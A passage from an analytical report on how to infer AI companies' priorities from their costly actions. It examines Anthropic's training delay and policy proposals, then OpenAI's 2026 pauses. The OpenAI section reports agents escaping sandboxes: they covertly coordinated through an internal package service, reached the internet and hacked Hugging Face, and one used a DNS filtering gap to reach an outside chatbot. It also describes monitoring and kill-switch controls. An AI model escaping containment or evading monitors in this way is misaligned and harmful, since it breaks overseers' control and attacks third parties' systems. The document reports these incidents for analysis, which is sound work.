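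As a signal to China, Lifland's proposed pause has an advantage over spending money. It would give up some of the American lead, which an aggressive state values more than a restrained one does.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures, which they would combine because each is weak alone:

- American officials could hold regular talks with rivals. Private assurances are cheap talk, but continuing contact can show whether intentions are changing.
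- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Nobody can yet make models follow such documents reliably, and rivals would struggle to check that they did.
- The government could appoint people with a record of restraint and give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons and first strikes.
- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
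- Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that lock important American assets after an American first strike.

The last two measures are speculative. A quantity of chips that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also be able to take the chips back by force. Weapons that only defend would reassure rivals only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and rivals could verify how they worked. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme case, in which rivals are unsure what the United States could or would do. A modest increase in the rivals' confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack.

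They also give two reasons why old evidence loses value. Power can shift, making a promise that was easy to keep among equals tempting to break. Intentions can also change, as people change their minds or new people take over. Both reasons apply to companies. A lab's conduct while rivals are close behind doesn't prove what it would do with a large lead, and a founder's promise may not bind the next chief executive.

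### Rival explanations

The same action often serves both safety and a company's commercial interests. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list three business reasons for safety research: it protects a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation and can make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers they found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 39 percent were about improving human feedback. Only one was about building simple demonstrations of AI deception for testing remedies, and none dealt with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. The counts are old and leave out unpublished work. Still, research that brings a company little commercial benefit is better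 evidence of its priorities than research that improves its products.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that companies that care only about profit can still invest in safety. In the model, companies such as travel agencies rent a language model from a provider. Mistakes like bad legal advice cost these companies money, so they invest in safety, and the provider does too because it can charge more for a safer model. The analysis covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risks, so it explains work on ordinary chatbot mistakes much better than work on loss of control.

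*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies have reason not to study or publicize harms that would hurt sales of their existing products. Calls for restraint may also have a commercial explanation. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

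An actor may also race because it expects others to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman model the choice between two states as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, that chance would have to be above 72 percent. The state would still rank the four outcomes in the same order, so an observer could infer more about its fears than about its priorities from a decision to race.

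Many supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, an actor that races may have helped cause its rivals to do the same, and it cannot excuse itself entirely by pointing to them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects people in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option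 if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies that endanger everyone. It does suggest that racing is poor evidence of recklessness. An actor's efforts to make a race less likely, such as supporting an agreement that rivals could verify, are more informative.

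A small group's conduct can reflect its capacity rather than its priorities. Universities do a lot of research on the inner workings of models partly because, as Delaney, Guest and Williams note, it doesn't require the largest models and suits academics' need to publish. Capacity also explains why Maria, the invented campaigner, put most of her staff on defense even though she wanted a treaty first. A group's budget shows its priorities only if it could have spent the money just as effectively on something else.

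### A lab with 100 units to spend

Northgate, a hypothetical lab, says that alignment comes first, but this year it spends 60 units on capabilities, 25 on alignment, 10 on defense and 5 on policy work. Anyone who reads its accounts will conclude that capabilities come first.

In May, Northgate has a model ready for release on June 1. Its alignment team thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, and asks for eight weeks to run a test that would find it. Waiting would cost 12 units in lost sales. The chief executive orders the test. Anyone who sees only this decision will conclude that Northgate ranks alignment first.

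Northgate's decision in May is better evidence of how it ranks the two aims than its average spending is, because in May it could not have both. Average spending also reflects prices. Chips are expensive, and some of the 60 units may pay for models that the alignment team needs to study.

Profit could still explain the test. If releasing a flawed model would cost Northgate 150 units in lawsuits and lost customers, its expected loss is 15 units, and a lab that cared only about money would pay 12 to avoid it. But if most of the harm would fall on other people and Northgate would lose only 40 units, its expected loss is 4. Testing would then leave it 8 units worse off, so a lab that cared only about money would not test.

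Suppose the smaller figure is right. A year later the same problem comes up, but the test would now take so long that it would cost 50 units, and Northgate releases the model without it. The lab was willing to give up 8 units to protect other people from this risk, but not 46. It puts alignment ahead of profit up to a point, which is probably what most companies mean when they say that something comes first.

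### What to record for each actor

The same three entries are needed for a lab, a campaign group or a strategist:

- its stated priority;
- the costliest relevant act, which may be something it built, delayed, funded, lobbied for or gave up;
- whether a rival explanation fits that act equally well.

"Equally well" is a comparison of probabilities. If 80 percent of labs that put safety first would order a certain test, but only 20 percent of labs that put profit first would, then seeing the test multiplies the odds that the lab puts safety first rather than profit by four. If the figures are 80 and 75 percent, the test is almost no evidence of the lab's priorities. An act of that kind leaves the question open and doesn't show that the actor was lying, whether it makes the actor look good or bad.

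## Anthropic: alignment research by a company at the frontier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that AI could become catastrophically dangerous and is also one of the companies building the most capable systems. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model.

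### The Race to the Top

In his November essay, Amodei defends building a technology he considers dangerous by arguing that the chance of disaster depends on how people build it and isn't fixed. Several companies can build powerful AI, he argues, and whether their models help terrorists or escape control depends on how the companies train, test and guard them. He and his co-founders therefore started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the frontier could make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be.

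Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top" and expects it to work in several ways. Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives other companies a reason to adopt the same practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

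Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes, however, that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer therefore depends on whether the caution it has spread outweighs the speed it has added. Nobody can measure that directly, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

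Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real and usually good, but objects that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, rivals who copy both Anthropic's practices and its pace will reach the dangerous stage sooner, with safeguards that don't work at that stage. He also points out that a company in second place can still lead others to improve, as Amodei admits. It would have less influence from there, but it would also put less pressure on everyone else to hurry.

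ControlAI campaigns to prevent any company, however careful, from building superintelligence. In an investor pitch deck quoted in the doctrines paper, Anthropic said it expected the leading companies to pull too far ahead for others to catch up. That is also hard to reconcile with a race meant to help competitors improve.

### From transparency to testing

Anthropic's demands on governments have become much stricter. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, it welcomed promises by more than 16 companies to follow safety plans and asked governments to enforce transparency about those plans. It later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

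In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why the company had asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024 it thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed useless requirements while missing the real danger. For this reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Transparency seemed a reasonable first step because it would produce evidence for better laws later.

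By June, Amodei thought this evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier systems could seriously threaten cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow. He proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei thought stricter controls might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to move too early.

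### The three steps and the five principles

Three months later he asked the industry to slow down. In the September essay, Amodei gives as his reasons the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing part in its own development. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
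- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements are legally difficult and would need government support.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if rivals can't tell whether the company is keeping it. Someone who works inside the company can see training runs that outsiders can't.

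The November essay turns part of this plan into principles for American legislation. Lifland quotes four of them at length and supports the first three without reservation.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test and audit the models.
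3. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. This is the purpose of the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.
5. The government would pace the frontier itself.

In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei considers two ways to carry out the last principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, or it could block the training and deployment of more capable models until safeguards improve to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power because he thinks the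 science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments about which models are safe enough. He would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust the companies.

The June proposals focused on whether a company may deploy a model. The largest change in the November principles is that they also cover training and internal use, where a model can help build its successor before any customer has seen it. This change follows from Amodei's belief that self-improvement has become the main source of speed in AI development.

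The stricter demands could reflect growing evidence of danger, as Amodei says, or they could reflect Anthropic's commercial position. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that slows everyone equally would preserve its lead. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

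Amodei has a reasonable reply, since most of his principles would transfer power from companies to regulators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes reducing liability for harm, even for companies that comply with the new rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself from competitors and lawsuits probably wouldn't ask for these terms. But Karpf could still be partly right, because a company with a lead can survive rules that would ruin a smaller one.

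### China and the length of a slowdown

Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

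He fears an authoritarian lead because he expects AI to confer so much power. In the June essay he imagines a data center with 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million work on military strategy and another 10 million on drones. A country three years behind in AI might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by accepting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

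This limits how long Amodei is willing to slow down. According to the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while the hope in the September essay is to gain an extra year or two for alignment. If American companies stopped advancing for a year and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the lead would be gone. To gain two years, the United States would have to widen its lead, slow China down or reach an agreement.

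Amodei's program includes export controls, better protection against theft of model weights, and talks with Beijing. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

A domestic slowdown might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and may steal algorithms and weights. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. A year's slowdown would then shorten the American lead by less than a year, though nobody knows how much less.

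Lifland's group nevertheless thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short, because it expects alignment to take many years even if AI helps with safety research. Lifland therefore objects that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, as if careful companies in one country could make the risk very small. This is a little unfair to the three-step plan, which includes global coordination. But Amodei's November principles concern American law, and he treats agreement with China as something to pursue "to the extent this is possible".

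In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI becomes so powerful that none of these matter, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This second objection is harder for Amodei to answer, because a lead in AI doesn't protect anyone if nobody can control the AI. The case against a halt therefore depends on alignment being solvable before the lead runs out. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about this without arguing for it.

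### Six weeks, or two to three days

In November, Anthropic made three separate decisions that news reports sometimes confused. It postponed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

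The pretraining delay attracted the most attention. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, that it would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Citing a footnote, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

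Using its model of how AI speeds up AI research, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because the delay holds back one training run while research continues with Anthropic's existing models.

A 42-day delay to a new model can set research back by only two days, but the setback depends heavily on how much the model adds to research. Suppose that existing models let researchers work at twice their old pace, and that the next model would raise this to 2.1 times. If the next model arrives 42 days late, the researchers lose 42 × 0.1 = 4.2 days of progress at the old pace, which they can make up in two days at 2.1 times that pace. If the next model would instead double their speed, from 2 to 4 times the old pace, the same delay would set them back by 21 days.

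Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect would also be much larger if the delayed model were itself the first dangerous one, because delaying it would then directly delay the danger. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that the delay gives alignment research significantly more time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period, and he calls this short trial a small first step. If the rule applies to every new model, the delays add up, because each model starts contributing to the next one later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods of different lengths would delay superintelligence. The table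 compares their results with the AI Futures Project's own.

| Measure | AI Futures Project | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later (60-day wait) |

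Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Their figures don't independently confirm the group's, since both come from the same model, and the group describes its estimates as very uncertain. But even 126 days is only about a third of a year, well short of what he hopes for. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A two-month delay would not change that forecast much.

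Whether the delay reveals a priority still depends on what Anthropic gave up. Amodei says six weeks is a large sacrifice for the company, and it can be one even if it barely changes the date of superintelligence. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors plainly did not think the delay would ruin the business.

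A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would expose it. The risk of exposure makes a fake pause unlikely, but Anthropic could still have chosen a convenient moment for a real one, which would have delayed it by much less than six weeks.

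### Staff and outside evaluators

Anthropic's staff transfers are probably better evidence of its priorities than the delay. Nolan reports that in recent months the company moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They come from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, so the company is giving up people who could have improved its next products.

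The profit motive explains part of this. Stronger security keeps competitors from stealing valuable model weights, and better safeguards against misuse reduce the risk of lawsuits and bans. Profit explains the alignment work less well, at least where researchers study dangers that today's customers don't notice. The sacrifice would also be smaller if AI agents could take over much of the employees' former work.

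Evidence that AI models can take over some of the research comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave METR access, and it spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

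The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which says self-improvement could advance faster than humans can control it. By letting METR in, Anthropic gave its critics some of their best evidence. A company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to do this, although one that wanted to impress investors with its speed might have welcomed the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate by Anthropic's own theory, since publishing the evidence might accelerate the race, but a company protecting trade secrets would say the same. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where Anthropic had cut the text, so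 readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

Anthropic has since placed evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company. This constrains Anthropic more than an essay does, because the evaluators could report a broken promise, though they can't stop a training run.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company released it in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. The original version committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's dangerous capabilities outpaced the company's safeguards.

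Anthropic dropped this as a firm promise in the third version, adopted in February 2026, and was no longer bound to stop if its rivals continued. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry.

In his June essay, Amodei defends flexible rules, saying that unimportant items on a fixed list of safety requirements can end up taking 95 percent of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. This is a good reason to revise the list, but a weaker reason to give up the promise to stop, which could have applied to whatever safeguards the company later thought necessary.

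The better defense of the change is that stopping alone may not help. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented odds. If the transition has an 80 percent chance of going well when a careful company leads and 60 percent when others do, the careful company should stay in the race. The argument fails if competition from Anthropic makes the other companies so reckless that the 80 percent falls below 60. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, so the size of this effect matters a great deal.

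The old promise has given way to a statement by Amodei that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic can decide whether it believes this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the room for disagreement in such judgments. METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

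In November, Anthropic postponed a training run because its alignment and security did not meet the standard the company wanted. The original policy would have required roughly the same thing in a serious case. Because no rule required this delay, it is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leaders currently want than a mandatory delay would have been. But it is weaker evidence of what they would do next year under more pressure, since they could reverse the decision without breaking a promise.

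### Model releases and military work

Anthropic kept releasing models while it called for a slower pace. Rojas lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Amodei's request allowed this, since pacing lets development continue. But if Anthropic believes the next 6 to 12 months are unusually dangerous, it is accepting a good deal of that danger by releasing models at this rate.

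Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and an employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. After METR published its findings, Mowshowitz (2026) reminded readers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "the labs could choose to stop."

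In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* links Amodei's belief that his company must help the United States to his fear that China's ruling party will develop more advanced AI. That could explain why Anthropic took the contract, but so could an ordinary wish for revenue.

In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military suppliers. Neither profit nor a simple desire for American supremacy explains the refusal well.

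Amodei makes a similar distinction between foreign and domestic power in his June proposals. He sees a legitimate case for using autonomous weapons against foreign enemies if the weapons are accountable to courts and other lawful authorities, but he would ban their use at home. He also worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, which is a concern about concentration of power more than about alignment.

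### Which priority fits best

Anthropic's current timetable seems to put coordination first. Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on limits now, before safety work falls further behind. But he also thinks a halt would be a mistake, and that a careful company should keep developing frontier models while it waits for an agreement. He wants coordinated limits mainly to give alignment researchers more time, but also to allow time for public debate.

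A desire for strategic advantage explains Amodei's support for export controls and a coalition of democracies, as well as some of the military work. It doesn't explain why he would impose waiting periods on American companies, or why Anthropic would stop training and give up six weeks of its own lead. His proposals are easier to understand if he wants a lead big enough that he can give up some of it for safety.

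Alignment-first is therefore the best single label for Anthropic, though keeping the lead over China limits how far the company is willing to go. Profit remains a serious rival explanation for the releases and much of the security work, but it explains less well why Anthropic moved staff to alignment and gave METR access.

The hardest test of whether Anthropic is alignment-first would come if American companies had almost lost their lead and alignment was still unsolved. Amodei has said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it thought safe development was impossible. He has not said what it would do if safe development were possible but needed five more years. If Anthropic kept racing in that situation, "strategic advantage" would be a more accurate label. If it stopped, or accepted a deal that gave up the lead, the case for calling it alignment-first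 would be much stronger than it is now.

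## OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's record on alignment starts with a promise it made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. They gave themselves four years, and planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the remaining alignment work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

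The promise covered only computing power OpenAI already had. If the company's supply grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the later total. The promise was still unusually specific, though outsiders had no way to check it.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20 percent and repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

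The pledge constrained OpenAI to some extent, since its own researchers could embarrass it by leaving if it broke the pledge. They did leave, and OpenAI seems to have accepted the embarrassment rather than give up the chips. This is fairly strong evidence that it ranked products above alignment in 2024, but weaker evidence of its ranking in 2026, when a badly aligned model can do much more damage to the company.

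OpenAI has kept a version of the team's plan. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, writes that the company wants automated researchers to work under human supervision on alignment and on deep learning generally. They would therefore speed up both safety research and the development of more capable models.

### Two escapes and two pauses

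In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese) reports that they wrote files into an internal service that stored software packages and used it as a message board. They then reached the internet through the same service and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

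OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

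Besides the breach, OpenAI's other stated reason for the August slowdown was early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI had therefore already promised part of the slowdown, and that part is weaker evidence of what the company wants than a voluntary delay would have been.

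OpenAI had to move each research job into a more secure environment before it could resume. Capacity was scarce, and the company moved safety and alignment work ahead of other research. However, it may also have needed results from that work before it could restart everything else, so commercial interest could have led to the same order.

The new safeguards use detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators to follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. This figure can't be compared directly with the Superalignment pledge because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the safeguards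 would add about 2 percent to the total.

The slowdown delayed Astra's release only briefly. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical, and customers were using it by September 11.

The second escape came on September 20, while an agent was training on a search task with restricted internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the halt also covered their use with tools. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. It also says that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent escaped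 and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused staff access to a model. This was one of three interruptions the company disclosed in about ten weeks.

| Disclosed | Trigger | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | A model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use | Staff access to that model | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
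| August 18 | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September 25 | A research model reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | ChatGPT and the developer service |

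### What a pause after an incident shows

If a lab pauses work after its software has broken into other companies' computers, that is weak evidence that it puts safety first, because lawsuits, regulators and its own security staff would push almost any company to stop. Suppose that 95 percent of safety-first labs and 80 percent of profit-first labs would pause after such a breach. Seeing the pause then multiplies the odds that the lab puts safety first by only about 1.2. If 30 percent of safety-first labs but only 5 percent of profit-first labs would pause without any incident, a precautionary pause multiplies the odds by six. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that a precautionary pause is much stronger evidence.

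A pause after an incident has the advantage that the company can't choose its timing. OpenAI had to stop whatever it was running when its model escaped, whereas Anthropic could have scheduled its November delay for a gap between training runs.

An incident, unlike a planned delay, also shows whether a company can stop its own models quickly. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. The company's August rules required staff to pause any activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

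The September halt is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the August one because OpenAI stopped its most advanced research for 11 days over a much less serious incident, in which an agent asked a chatbot a question. Public pressure is another possible explanation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. But OpenAI says the halt began on September 20, five days before that disclosure, so a wish for better headlines that day does not fully explain it.

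The 11-day halt to research may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it would usually be. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI could probably have used some of the idle research chips to serve customers.

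### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, turned these lessons into rules for three stages of a model's lifecycle. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

1. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Frontier models train without internet access, and the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first.
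2. During internal use, staff give the model real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor.
3. Before public release, OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models. Once a model is out, the company also investigates suspicious users across many accounts.

A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so it can stop a job even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in the program. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too. The system is a direct response to the two and a half hours in September.

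日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's chief scientist calls alignment the core problem of AI research, but the label "alignment-first" is complicated by the company's use of containment to keep training models whose alignment it doesn't trust. A company might do this for a while because it thought success depended above all on solving alignment and its researchers needed capable models to study, or because it mainly wanted the next product.

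Under the rules, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence for its safety falls short, but OpenAI decides how much evidence is enough. An internal group of its leaders advises on safeguards, management can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as something to work towards, because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict.

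OpenAI's statements about its technical work can fairly be called alignment-first. Its conduct since 2023 better fits a company that puts products first but will accept costly interruptions when it loses control of a model. The interruptions of 2026 are much stronger evidence of concern for safety than anything that came of the Superalignment pledge.

### Google DeepMind

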